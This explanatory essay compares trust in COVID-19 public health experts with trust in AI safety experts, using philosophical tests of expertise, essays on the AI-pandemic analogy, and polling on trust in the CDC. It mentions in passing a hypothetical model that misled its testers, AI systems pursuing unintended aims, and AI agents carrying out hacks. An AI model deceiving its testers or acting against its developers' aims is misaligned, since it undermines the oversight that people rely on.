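# COVID-19 Public Health Experts and AI Safety Experts: How Their Positions Differ and Which Lessons About Trust Carry Over

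## The two expert communities and what it means to trust them

Public health experts and AI safety experts both warn of large-scale harm and recommend ways to prevent it. Public health experts guided the response to COVID-19, which the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. AI safety experts warn that advanced artificial intelligence could cause as much damage or far more. People on several sides of the AI debate cite the pandemic as a lesson in how far to trust experts who predict disaster. That lesson carries over only to the extent that the two groups are alike. Public health bodies held official powers and could compare their claims with counts of cases and deaths. AI safety experts mostly have no such powers and no record of the catastrophe they fear, and many of them work for the companies they warn about.

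### Public health experts

The COVID-19 public health experts were the epidemiologists, physicians and officials who advised or led the response to the pandemic. They worked in bodies such as the WHO, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers in a crisis. Some became household names. *Should I Do as I'm Told?* (Bennett, 2020) recounts how the British prime minister opened daily press conferences in March 2020 with the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, on one side and the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, on the other. Sweden went further and left much of its response to the state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, who arguably had a higher profile than the prime minister, according to Cardiff University's *Following the science*.

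These experts made factual claims about how the virus spread, how many people it would kill and which measures would slow it. They also asked hundreds of millions of people to change how they lived. Social distancing meant closing businesses and public spaces, stopping all but essential journeys and keeping those at greatest risk at home. The police could not have forced all of this on an unwilling population, so the measures depended on people complying voluntarily. Early British research that Bennett cites found that people were generally willing to follow the rules, but that the poorest were the least able to isolate themselves.

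### AI safety experts

AI safety experts are researchers who study how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it. They are a small share of AI researchers. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) guessed that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Counts that include policy staff and university groups are higher, and every count depends on who qualifies.

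AI safety experts work for a wider range of employers than public health officials do. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected AI safety papers for analysis from AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta), non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR, university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and one government body, the UK AI Security Institute. Grants come from philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving and from the UK AI Security Institute. *Math for AI safety* (2026) includes both in its list of funders.

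Much of the daily work in AI safety is less apocalyptic than the field's reputation. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted safety papers by subject and found that 55.9% of those from 2020 tried to understand how models work, compared with 32.5% in 2025. Over the same period, the share on attacking, defending and restraining models, or on mapping the threats they pose, rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, shrank from 17.6% to 0.6%. The early shares are uncertain because few such papers existed. A researcher who claims to have broken a chatbot's safeguards can demonstrate it the same day. The public hears a different kind of warning, that AI systems more capable than people may pursue aims nobody intended or may help someone build a weapon of mass killing. Some of these experts think there is a serious possibility that AI will kill all humans or permanently remove them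 from control.

AI safety experts make requests mainly of a few companies and governments. They ask developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, or to hold back models that the developers cannot control, and they ask legislators to require these steps. They want attention and perhaps a vote from everyone else.

### Why laypeople rely on experts

Few people can check an epidemic model or a neural network experiment for themselves. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, notes that people routinely trust doctors to diagnose them, lawyers to read statutes and auditors to check accounts, often without understanding the experts' reasons. According to *Science communication and public trust in science*, scientists also have to trust experts outside their own specialism, because research now depends on instruments and models that only a few people fully understand.

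Trusting experts becomes difficult when they disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can justifiably believe one putative expert over another without becoming an expert himself. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on an expert as necessarily blind. Goldman thinks this is too pessimistic, because a listener can learn a good deal about a speaker without learning the subject. He imagines someone sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while a speaker describes the passing traffic. The listener has some reason to believe the speaker, but loses it if he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded.

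*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices stand little chance of settling an expert dispute on its merits, but doubts that they reliably do better by assessing the experts instead. Goldman himself claims only that novices can sometimes assess the experts successfully, and his account is useful here mainly because it separates the kinds of evidence they might use.

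### Goldman's five tests

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that laypeople can use to decide which experts to trust: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice cannot tell whether much of what an expert says in a dispute is true. Goldman calls such statements esoteric. The novice can still watch how the experts handle each other's objections. If one answers every objection and the other never manages to, that is some evidence that the first knows more, but it is weak, because a trained debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression.

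**Agreement.** It seems natural to count heads, and Goldman shows when counting fails. Suppose experts X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. By Bayes' rule, X's belief should move a listener according to the ratio

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

Learning that Y agrees multiplies this ratio by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

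If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same holds if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, provided the rate does not depend on whether H is true. Suppose X is four times as likely to believe H when it is true as when it is false, and the listener starts at even odds. Learning that X believes H raises the listener's probability for H to 80%. Agreement from a second expert who is equally reliable and fully independent raises it to about 94%, while agreement from a thousand disciples of X leaves it at 80%. Y's agreement adds evidence even if Y did not work in isolation, as long as Y examined X's reasons critically and might have caught a mistake.

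Degrees, professional licences and posts at known institutions show that other experts have judged someone competent. Goldman treats these appraisals as a form of agreement, because experts award credentials to candidates who have mastered the methods and facts they themselves accept. If the experts in a field share an error, they can therefore give credentials to people who have learned the same error.

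**Interests and biases.** When one expert has a reason to distort the truth and a rival has none, the novice should lean towards the rival. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole discipline, such as a tendency to overstate evidence to attract funding, is harder for outsiders to detect than one expert's financial interest.

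Goldman suspects that an expert's **track record** may be the novice's best evidence. Hardly anyone today can work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Someone who repeatedly predicts such things correctly must know something others don't. Goldman adds that a few proven experts can lend credibility to many others, because they train students and can vouch for colleagues.

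### Believing experts and following their advice

Goldman's novice wants to know what to believe. During the pandemic people also had to decide what to do, and Bennett argues that this calls for a different kind of trust. Epistemic trust means believing something because an expert says it is true, while recommendation trust means accepting that one should do something because an expert advises it. Epistemic trust requires good reason to think the expert is competent and sincere. Recommendation trust also requires good reason to think the advice serves one's own interests, which for Bennett include the things and people one cares about.

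In a later paper, *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, Bennett gives the example of a member of an ethnic minority who accepts everything public health scientists report about the virus. But she suspects that the experts have overlooked communities like hers, and that a work-from-home strategy suits office workers far better than people in low-paid service work. She has made no error about the science, but she doubts that the people giving the advice understood how hard it would be on her.

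In a parallel case in AI, a safety researcher might tell a legislator that a new model misled its testers and that nobody yet knows how to prevent this. She believes both claims but declines to support the researcher's proposal for a two-year halt to the training of larger models, perhaps because she gives more weight to the medical research such models could speed up, or because she expects foreign developers to use the two years to pull ahead. More evidence that the model misled its testers would not resolve either concern.

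The two cases also differ in whose trust is needed. In 2020, public health experts needed recommendation trust from nearly everyone, while AI safety experts need it mostly from officials and executives. An executive may correctly see that a delay is against the company's interest, in which case persuasion is unlikely to work and only a law would secure the delay. Bennett distinguishes this kind of compliance from trust, because someone who complies for fear of the state is not trusting anybody.

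One survey experiment suggests that attributing demanding advice to experts can make people disagree with it more. *Trusting Covid-19 recommendations* reports this effect for the advice to avoid social gatherings. The effect was less common for easy advice, such as taking exercise, and occurred only when that advice was attributed to government experts. The result fits Bennett's distinction, though it does not show that the same people believed the experts on the facts.

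Bennett's distinction also weakens two of Goldman's tests. *Judging Expert Trustworthiness* points out that a doctorate in epidemiology is not evidence that someone understands what a dying patient or a religious congregation values. When academics agree on what people should do, those who feel shut out of academic life may even be put off, because they can read the agreement as a sign that the academics share a class outlook.

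### Where the two communities differ on these tests

Official authority is a legal or institutional power to issue orders or guidance that others must or are expected to follow. It also affects third-party appraisals of experts, because a government that appoints a chief medical officer publicly vouches for that person. The drawback is that the expert's credibility then depends partly on the government's. AI safety experts have few such official endorsements outside bodies like the UK AI Security Institute. They are appraised largely within their own community, which relies heavily on trust and reputation, according to an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026).

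Judging experts by their track records requires outcome data, meaning records of how often a harm has happened and to whom. Epidemiologists had such data within weeks, though it was imperfect. There is none for human extinction, and nobody would be left to check a forecast of it that came true. AI safety experts can build a track record on smaller predictions, but it takes expertise to judge how far success on those supports the claim about extinction. A layperson who can't use track records, Goldman's best test, has to rely more on his other tests, including the experts' arguments, which novices are poorly equipped to judge.

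The value of expert agreement depends on how independently the experts formed their views. Ahmed and colleagues describe the AI safety community as close-knit, with its own jargon and a risk of monoculture. In a monoculture, another expert's agreement adds the least evidence. Epidemiologists also share teachers and models, and Goldman thinks such interdependence is widespread in every field, so the two communities differ in degree.

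Goldman's test of interests favours disinterested experts, but industry ties make them harder for a layperson to find in AI. AI companies employ many of the people who warn about AI, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all appear among the reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers. Their presence does not make the report wrong. People who dismiss the warnings may also have money in AI.

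Because of these differences, a lesson from the pandemic may transfer to AI or invert. It transfers if advice that would have protected trust in public health also protects trust in AI safety experts. It inverts if the same advice harms AI risk communication, or if AI safety experts need the opposite advice. The advice to speak with one voice may invert. Early in the pandemic, nearly three-quarters of Americans thought they had received conflicting information, according to a survey cited in *Science communication and public trust in science*, and an obvious remedy was for health agencies to agree on a message before announcing it. If a few hundred AI researchers who already know one another did the same, outsiders would have more reason to see them as followers of a guru.

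## Two opposite lessons that people draw from COVID-19 for AI

People who compare AI with COVID-19 mostly draw one of two lessons. Some remember that nearly everyone dismissed the few people who saw the virus coming, and conclude that early warnings about AI deserve more attention. Others remember school closures and stay-at-home orders, and conclude that frightened experts can do more damage than the thing they fear. Both lessons can be accurate about COVID-19 because they come from different months of the pandemic, even though they lead to opposite conclusions about AI.

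### The warnings that people dismissed

An early version of the first lesson came from within AI safety. Krakovna (2020), in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, asked what the pandemic implied for a gradual arrival of advanced AI. She used AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow version would mean growth of about 19% a year over those four years.

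Krakovna argued that COVID-19 gave the world's institutions chances to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that they had a problem, and that most of them wasted those chances. A slow AI takeoff sounds safer because it would offer the same chances. Health agencies had dealt with SARS, but the lessons did not carry over well because the new virus could spread from people without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing while the epidemic spread in China, and most did neither. As late as March 2020, people were calling the virus overblown or comparing it to flu, and some officials were offering reassurance. Anyone who acted in time had to act before there was a consensus, and risked looking hysterical. Krakovna expects the same with AI, where people who dismiss the risk often pass for prudent sceptics.

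She labelled the post "fairly speculative". When she returned to it after the Omicron variant spread, she generally stood by it and added examples. The UK put off a lockdown against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas, and both Canada and the UK answered Omicron with travel bans after it was already spreading locally. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that smaller AI disasters could teach institutions to respond to larger ones.

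Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments on the post that the response to COVID-19 had been worse than it could have been. He doubted that AI would go the same way, for three reasons.

Shah's first reason was that the pandemic created problems nobody had recent experience of, such as worldwide shortages of supplies. He expected the effects of misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend) to change greatly as the systems grew more powerful, but he expected the underlying causes to stay much the same, so researchers could study them early. Another commenter replied that governments had also failed at problems they understood well. Shah agreed and added a note to his comment saying that novelty did not really explain the failure. Krakovna thought even the shortage of protective equipment had been easy to predict.

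Shah also noted that most institutions acted within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March 2020. He argued that this was probably too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI if the important decisions stretched over several years. He acknowledged that AI may never produce the kind of obvious crisis that makes governments hurry, which would weaken his argument. Another difficulty is that, as one participant pointed out, the world had already been through swine flu, bird flu and Ebola. Counting from those outbreaks, governments had well over a decade to prepare for COVID-19, and the extra time did not help much.

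The third disagreement was about prevention. Shah argued that developers can decline to release a dangerous AI system, whereas nobody can completely stop new diseases from appearing. Krakovna answered that governments can make pandemics rarer by reducing contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory safety. Shah agreed, but said the fair comparison would then be with efforts to prevent pandemics before 2020, and he was unsure whether those had been especially poor. His point about prevention is his best, because Krakovna's examples are mostly of governments reacting badly to something that had already started, but it depends on developers being willing to hold a system back.

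Another commenter thought the pandemic looked more like a fast takeoff, since the virus went from irrelevant to overwhelming within weeks. Krakovna replied that she thought the response during 2020 was most relevant to a takeoff lasting months, while the world's readiness before 2020 was a better guide to a slow one. She added that she was not very confident in the analogy overall.

### Shumer's February 2020

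The comparison reached a far larger audience in February 2026 through *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). Shumer asked readers to recall February 2020, when a person stockpiling toilet paper seemed to have spent too long in odd corners of the internet. He thought AI had reached the same "this seems overblown" stage of something much bigger than COVID-19.

Despite that opening, the essay is mainly about jobs. Shumer runs a company that makes AI writing tools, and he says AI now does the technical work he used to do. He can describe an app in plain English, leave for four hours and return to a finished product. He expects lawyers, accountants and other people who work at a screen to have the same experience within a few years. He advises readers to pay for the best models, practise with them for an hour a day, build up savings and be careful about new debt, but he doesn't ask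 governments to do anything.

Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, objects first to the mathematics. COVID-19 infections could not grow exponentially for ever, because the virus would run out of people. They followed a logistic curve, which in its standard form is

growth per day = r × N × (1 − N/K),

where N is the number of people infected so far, K is the ceiling and r is the early growth rate. Coogan expects AI to change daily life in a series of such curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust between them. The formula also shows why this is a limited reply to Shumer. When N is 1% of K, the curve grows at 99% of the exponential rate, so someone looking at case numbers in February 2020 could not have told the two apart. The ceiling matters a great deal for how large the change eventually becomes, but it offers little reassurance to someone near the start of the curve.

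Coogan's second, stronger objection is that anyone could catch COVID-19, so it made sense to warn everyone, whereas software that writes software will affect some jobs long before others. Patients still want a human surgeon, for example. Shumer partly concedes this, since he says robots are "not quite there yet" and recommends work that requires physical presence. COVID-19 was also far more dangerous to the old than to the young. But Coogan is right that a warning to everyone conveys the same urgency to a surgeon and a programmer, even though they don't face the same risk.

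RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) criticizes Shumer for describing no mechanism of harm beyond job loss. That description is fair, since Shumer's essay is about jobs. The objection becomes serious when people cite the essay as a warning of extinction, which Shumer does not argue for.

Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing*, accept that AI can complete complex tasks at record speed, but they object to the tone of Shumer's essay. They argue that opening with a pandemic that killed millions is bound to frighten people, and that frightened voters push legislators to restrict a technology that could help them. As an example of such help, they cite a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness and get him the care he needed. They acknowledge that Shumer later said he had not meant to scare anyone, but reply that he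 should have known he would.

Chilson and Frazier also accuse Shumer of wanting people to become "preppers rather than creators", which is hard to reconcile with his essay's advice to build apps and write books. They say he seems to want the panicked, protective behaviour of the pandemic, which they consider excessive even for a virus. Their accusation is easier to understand given that they were thinking of the COVID restrictions, while Shumer was thinking of the weeks before them.

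Neither side can use its memory of 2020 to show whether Shumer is right about AI. People who had warned about the virus were dismissed and then vindicated, but dismissal is evidence for a warning only if people dismiss true warnings more often than false ones. If the public dismissed 80% of true early warnings and 95% of false ones, for example, dismissal would count slightly against a warning. People remember those who stockpiled in February 2020 because they turned out to be right, but hardly anyone keeps track of those who stockpiled for disasters that never came.

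### The experts who went too far

*How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* (Bate, January 2026) gives the more careful version of the second lesson. Before the pandemic, Bate expected fears about AI to fade as fears about railways and bicycles had. COVID-19 changed his mind about institutions. He argues that governments and expert bodies met uncertainty with extraordinary measures, justified them with worst-case models, pushed rival hypotheses aside and rarely admitted mistakes. He blames incentives more than individual experts. In his view, institutions reward confidence over humility, especially when the public is afraid, and seldom give back emergency powers.

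Bate then applies this to AI. People who think advanced AI is dangerous want it restrained, and only governments and international bodies have the power to do that. But these are the institutions Bate least trusts to use such power sparingly and give it up afterwards. He calls this the oversight paradox, and he fears permanent emergency control over computing, research and information. He says he is not arguing for complacency about AI.

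Bate withholds what Bennett calls recommendation trust because he doubts the institutions that would carry out the proposals. A law that expired automatically after two years might partly address this concern.

Bate's essay has two weaknesses. It describes pandemic policy only in general terms, without examining a particular country or measure, so a reader who thinks the lockdowns were justified has no specific claims to check. It also counts competition among the forces that restrain private companies. Earlier in the essay, Bate summarises the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic AI safety writers, that competition makes AI companies cut corners, but he never explains why they are wrong.

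Cruder versions appeared later in 2026. Townhall's *Enough of This Neurosis* (2026) claims that some of the loudest voices on AI are the same people who said COVID-19 would kill everyone. It also claims that the overreaction did more lasting damage than the virus, but gives no figures for either. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* mocks the idea that only experts can oversee AI, given their record on the financial crisis, radical Islam and the pandemic. Both columns hold the failings of one group of experts against another. An epidemiologist's bad forecast is very weak evidence of whether a computer scientist understands neural networks. Bate's argument avoids this problem because it concerns the governments and international bodies that would have to act in both cases.

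Lind (2026) makes the comparison with COVID-19 in his title, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, but writes mainly about regulation. He thinks existing laws, with some changes, can deal with the threats from AI, and he notes that Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, have both taken roughly this position. He rejects both industry self-regulation and a comprehensive new regime. He argues that both treat AI as a single technology, when it is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security.

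The strength of this argument doesn't depend on COVID-19. It works best for harms that courts and regulators already handle, such as a defective medical product. It works less well for human extinction, the harm mentioned in the title, because nobody would be left to prosecute the company. Lind's approach therefore depends on that risk being small, or on prosecutors stepping in before a dangerous system is released.

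### Three phases of the pandemic

The first lesson rests mainly on January to March 2020, when governments had warnings and did little, and the second on the following months and years, when officials issued orders. A person can consistently believe that the same government did too little in February and too much the following winter. Krakovna's example of the Omicron travel bans fits either lesson, because bans imposed after the variant had arrived were both late and pointlessly restrictive.

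Both lessons leave out the years before 2020, when specialists in pandemic preparedness asked governments to get ready for a disease that did not yet exist. The table compares all three phases with the position of AI safety experts in late 2026.

| | Preparedness experts before 2020 | January to March 2020 | Period of official orders | AI safety experts today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Official authority** | Panels could only urge governments to act, though some members held public office | Governments had emergency powers, but many had not yet used them | Officials closed schools and businesses and told people to stay at home | Very little; some campaigners want laws to stop the most advanced development |
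| **Outcome data** | Deaths and costs from past epidemics | Early, incomplete counts of cases and deaths | Regular counts of cases and deaths | None for extinction; some records of smaller incidents |
| **Agreement** | Broad agreement that the world was unprepared | Slow to form; comparisons with flu lasted into March | Broad on the danger, weaker on masks, airborne spread and restrictions | Sharp disagreement about extinction; some critics accept other serious risks |
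| **Industry ties** | Public and charitable funding, though members' own fields stood to gain | Few obvious ones | Governments relied on companies that sold vaccines and tests | Many work for the companies that build the technology |

AI safety experts look least like the officials of the later pandemic because they have no power to close anything. In September 2026 UnHerd (2026) reported that the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in the UK. The campaigners are asking Parliament for a power they do not yet have, but Bate's warning still applies to what might happen if they succeed.

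The early months of 2020 are a closer match to the AI debate on authority and agreement, but not on data. By February 2020 people could see that the disease was killing people in China, so a sceptic could doubt how far it would spread or how many it would kill, but not that it could kill. With AI, people dispute whether a system could cause extinction at all. The early warnings about the virus also didn't depend on employees of a company that was making it. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* traces the alarm of September 2026 to Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher who had just left Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%. The article complains that people assumed those who build the technology must know best.

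### The preparedness experts of 2019

That leaves the preparedness experts as the most promising comparison. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel set up by the WHO and the World Bank, published its first annual report, *A World at Risk*, on 18 September 2019, less than six months before the WHO declared a pandemic. The report warned of "a very real threat" that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy.

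Both figures were based on the 1918 influenza pandemic, which infected a third of the world's population and killed as many as 50 million people. The board considered a similar disease in a world with four times as many people, where travellers can reach any country in under 36 hours. The economic figure was a World Bank estimate that a pandemic like the one in 1918 would cost $3 trillion, or up to 4.8% of global output.

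Preparation was cheap by comparison. According to World Bank and WHO analyses, most countries would need to spend an average of $1 to $2 per person a year to reach an acceptable level of preparedness, or roughly $8 billion to $15 billion a year worldwide. This spending would pay for itself if it prevented one $3 trillion pandemic every 200 to 400 years, even without counting lives saved.

Governments mostly did not pay. The board described "a cycle of panic and neglect", in which money arrives during an outbreak and stops afterwards. Every country had adopted a binding treaty on health emergencies, the International Health Regulations, yet only a third had the capacities it requires. Fifty-nine countries had written national action plans, but none was fully financed. The G7 had promised at four meetings to help 76 countries prepare, but its members had not monitored whether they kept the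 promise.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in autumn 2026 that at least 11 high-level panels had made recommendations on pandemic preparedness since 2009, but governments never implemented most of them. They wrote that even after COVID-19, funding covered only a fraction of the need. They suspect that voters reward politicians for disaster relief but not for preparation.

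Not everyone counts the preparedness warnings as a success. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* lists a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would "kill tens of millions" among failed panics, because COVID-19 killed 7 million over three years. That figure is close to the official count, which misses many deaths, and distancing and vaccines held the number down. The objection still has some force against the board, whose worst case did not happen. The board gave a scenario without a probability, so COVID-19 cannot show whether its estimate was accurate. It was right about the type of disease and about the world not being ready.

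The board resembled AI safety experts in some respects. It warned about something that had not happened yet, and it could only ask leaders to act. Even the head of the WHO could only urge them to "fix the roof before the rain comes", as the National Academy of Medicine's *World at Risk from Deadly Pandemics* records. But the board was much closer to official power than most AI safety experts are. Its 15 members included Anthony Fauci, the head of China's CDC and the health ministers of Rwanda and Russia.

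Warnings about pandemics also rested on a different kind of evidence from warnings about AI. The WHO had tracked 1,483 epidemic events in 172 countries between 2011 and 2018, and researchers had estimated the economic cost of SARS, Ebola and the 2009 flu. AI safety experts have no such record for extinction, and they cannot quote a figure like the $1 to $2 per person for pandemic preparedness. Testing a model before release may be cheap, but halting the development of more powerful models would mean giving up benefits that nobody knows how to value.

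Ties to industry also differ. Germany, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the charity Resolve to Save Lives paid for the board's secretariat. Several members had a professional interest in the board's advice, but none of them worked for a company whose main product was the hazard it warned about. Fauci, for example, ran a research institute, and the board called for more research funding.

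Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments underinvest in protection against pandemics and large cyberattacks, and that AI makes such existing risks worse. These risks have precedents, and insurers already take them seriously. Lloyd's, for example, does not insure against severe state-backed cyberattacks. Narayanan and Kapoor do not extend the argument to extinction, because they think those warnings are sincere but wrong. An AI safety expert who warns about cyberattacks is therefore in much the same position as the board was in 2019. One who warns about extinction has the same difficulty getting governments to act early, but lacks the board's evidence from past disasters.

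The board's experience also shows that better evidence is not always enough. The board had data and famous members, and its proposals were inexpensive, but governments still neglected its advice. Their neglect of AI warnings is therefore poor evidence that the warnings are false. The public may be no more attentive. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a series of hacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 drew a tiny fraction of the attention that Coxon's prediction of extinction received soon afterwards.

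## Official powers and the trust that went with them

In 2019, preparedness experts could only urge governments to act. From March 2020, governments turned the advice of public health experts into orders that police could enforce. The experts issued few of those orders, yet many people blamed them for closed schools and lost income.

### How advice became law in the United Kingdom

In the UK, scientists advised ministers, who made the decisions. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry is an independent investigation chaired by Baroness Hallett, and its Module 2 covers political decision-making. The *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes how the first lockdown came about.

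The government at first tried only to slow the spread of the virus. By 13 March 2020 it was clear that the country had several times as many cases as officials had estimated, and that hospitals might not cope. On 16 March ministers asked people to keep their distance and to stay at home if they or someone in their household might be infected. These requests had no legal force. A week later, on clear advice from their scientists, all four UK governments imposed a lockdown, and within days police could fine people who broke it.

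The Inquiry rejects the criticism that this lockdown was wrong, but faults it for coming a week late. According to modelling, the delay led to about 23,000 additional deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The Inquiry adds that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made a mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

Later in 2020, ministers often departed from the advice they received. England lifted most restrictions on 4 July, although advisers had warned that this was high-risk. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed tighter restrictions, and it introduced them on 23 October. Northern Ireland's advisers asked for six weeks of restrictions and got four. The UK government also subsidised restaurant meals that summer. Chris Whitty called the scheme "eat out to help out the virus", according to the BBC. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, has defended it as a way to save jobs.

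The public had little chance of seeing these disagreements. Ministers said so often that they were "following the science" that the BBC's health correspondent called it a mantra. The phrase suggested that evidence alone could settle what to do. An epidemiologist can estimate how many infections a month of school closures would prevent, but whether that justifies a month of lost teaching depends on what the government wants to achieve. The Inquiry praises the quality and speed of SAGE's advice, but finds that the government made the advice less useful by not stating clear objectives. Whitty and Patrick Vallance stood beside the prime minister at press conferences, so viewers could easily mistake a political choice for a scientific finding.

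Officials also made it unclear which instructions were advice and which were law. The Inquiry found that this confusion undermined trust and compliance, and in some cases made enforcement practically impossible. Allegations that ministers and their advisers had broken the rules further damaged confidence in government.

Northern Ireland's chief medical officer had managerial responsibilities in the Department of Health as well as an advisory role. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends removing those responsibilities and making the post an independent advisory one.

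### How guidance became rules in the United States

In the United States, the CDC published guidance, and governors, mayors and school boards decided what to make compulsory. California's governor ordered residents to stay at home on 19 March 2020, and most other governors soon did the same. The CDC also issued a few binding orders, including a September 2020 ban on many evictions, which the Supreme Court ended in August 2021. But the agency had less power than its reputation suggested. In its 2022 review of itself, it was still asking for the authority to require others to report data to it.

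Voluntary guidance can work much like an order. A school board without an epidemiologist had little basis for departing from the CDC's advice, and could point to the agency when parents complained. The quality of the guidance therefore mattered a great deal, and the review was harsh about it. After some 120 interviews with staff and outside partners, it concluded that the documents were often too long and so full of caveats that the public and the media missed the main message. The CDC sometimes released the scientific background only after the guidance, and it wrote some guidance without consulting the people who would have to carry it out.

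The review acknowledged "some large, public mistakes". Rochelle Walensky, then the CDC's director, told staff that the agency's performance "did not reliably meet expectations", according to The Day's *CDC, under fire, lays out plan to become more nimble and accountable*. The experts were therefore to blame for confusing guidance and slow data, but elected officials and school boards made most decisions about how long to keep a school closed.

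The review recommends that CDC staff draft at least two options for any new guidance and set out the benefits, harms and practicality of each. That would make it harder for a politician to present a choice as the only scientific possibility.

### How far trust fell

The most striking figures are for doctors, who issued almost none of the orders. *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova et al., 2024) draws on 24 waves of an online survey of 443,455 Americans. The share who trusted physicians and hospitals "a lot" fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024, with declines in every demographic group examined.

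The fall in those figures includes people who moved from "a lot" of trust to "some". In two waves from 2023, 42% of participants chose "a lot", 47% chose "some", and under 3% chose "not at all". Trust was also unusually high at the start. Perlis and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which the share of Americans who rated doctors' ethics highly rose from 65% in 2019 to 77% in 2020. By 2023 that share had dropped well below its pre-pandemic level, so trust did fall, but a comparison with April 2020 overstates the loss.

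The survey question also changed in August 2022, from asking about trust to handle the COVID-19 outbreak to asking about trust to do what is right in general. The researchers put both versions to 4,001 people and found a correlation of 0.76. People who gave high answers to one version therefore tended to give high answers to the other, but the two versions could still produce different percentages. The decline appeared both before and after the change, which is better evidence that the new wording did not create it.

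KFF, an American health policy research organisation, has the longest series of data on trust in the CDC. KFF's president, quoted in TechTarget's *47% of patients trust CDC, down from start of RFK Jr. tenure*, says that 85% of Americans trusted the agency in 2020, including 90% of Republicans. In January 2026, KFF (2026) surveyed 1,426 adults and found that 47% trusted the CDC for reliable information about vaccines. Hamel and Kearney (2026), in *Vaccine Attitudes and Trust*, warn that KFF's wording changed over the years. A poll of 2,205 adults by the de Beaumont Foundation and Harvard asked about trust in the CDC's health recommendations.

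| Date | Poll | Trust in the CDC for | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | KFF | Information about coronavirus | 85% | – | 90% |
| June 2023 | KFF | The right health recommendations | 66% | – | – |
| September 2023 | KFF | Vaccine information | 63% | 88% | 40% |
| January 2025 | KFF | The right health recommendations | 61% | – | – |
| Spring 2025 | de Beaumont Foundation | Health recommendations | 77% | 92% | 63% |
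| September 2025 | KFF | Vaccine information | 50% | 64% | – |
| January 2026 | KFF | Vaccine information | 47% | 55% | 43% |
| Published June 2026 | de Beaumont Foundation | Health recommendations | 50% | 34% | 67% |

Two polls taken within months of each other in 2025 found trust in the CDC at 61% and 77%. Because differences between pollsters can be as large as the decline in trust over several years, it is safer to compare results within one poll series. In KFF's polling, about half of the public trusted the CDC's vaccine information in July 2026, much the same as in January.

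Most of the decline in Republicans' trust in the agency came between 2020 and 2023. Democrats still overwhelmingly trusted it in 2023, but their trust fell sharply after Donald Trump returned to office and put new people in charge of it.

Trust in scientists as a group held up much better. According to Pew Research figures that KFF cited in 2026, 77% of Americans were confident that scientists act in the public interest, compared with 27% for elected officials.

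### What the surveys cannot explain

Many people think trust fell because experts overreached, demanding too much and interfering in decisions that were not theirs. The surveys cannot confirm this, because restrictions, deaths, official mistakes, false rumours and partisan attacks on scientists all came at the same time, and no group of Americans went through the pandemic without them.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit the overreach explanation well. Trust in doctors was still falling in January 2024, long after most states had lifted their restrictions. Perlis and colleagues also cite a large study in which trust in physicians rose markedly in China, which had some of the world's strictest lockdowns. However, people there may be less free to criticise.

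The same researchers asked participants to explain their answers. They used a language model to sort 200 responses from people with little or no trust in doctors and hospitals into themes. The most common theme was that medicine puts money before patients (35%), followed by poor care (27.5%) and the influence of outside interests and agendas (13.5%). Complaints about mandates were not common enough to form their own theme, though they may be included under outside influence or in the 19.5% labelled "other". People might well have given different reasons for distrusting the CDC.

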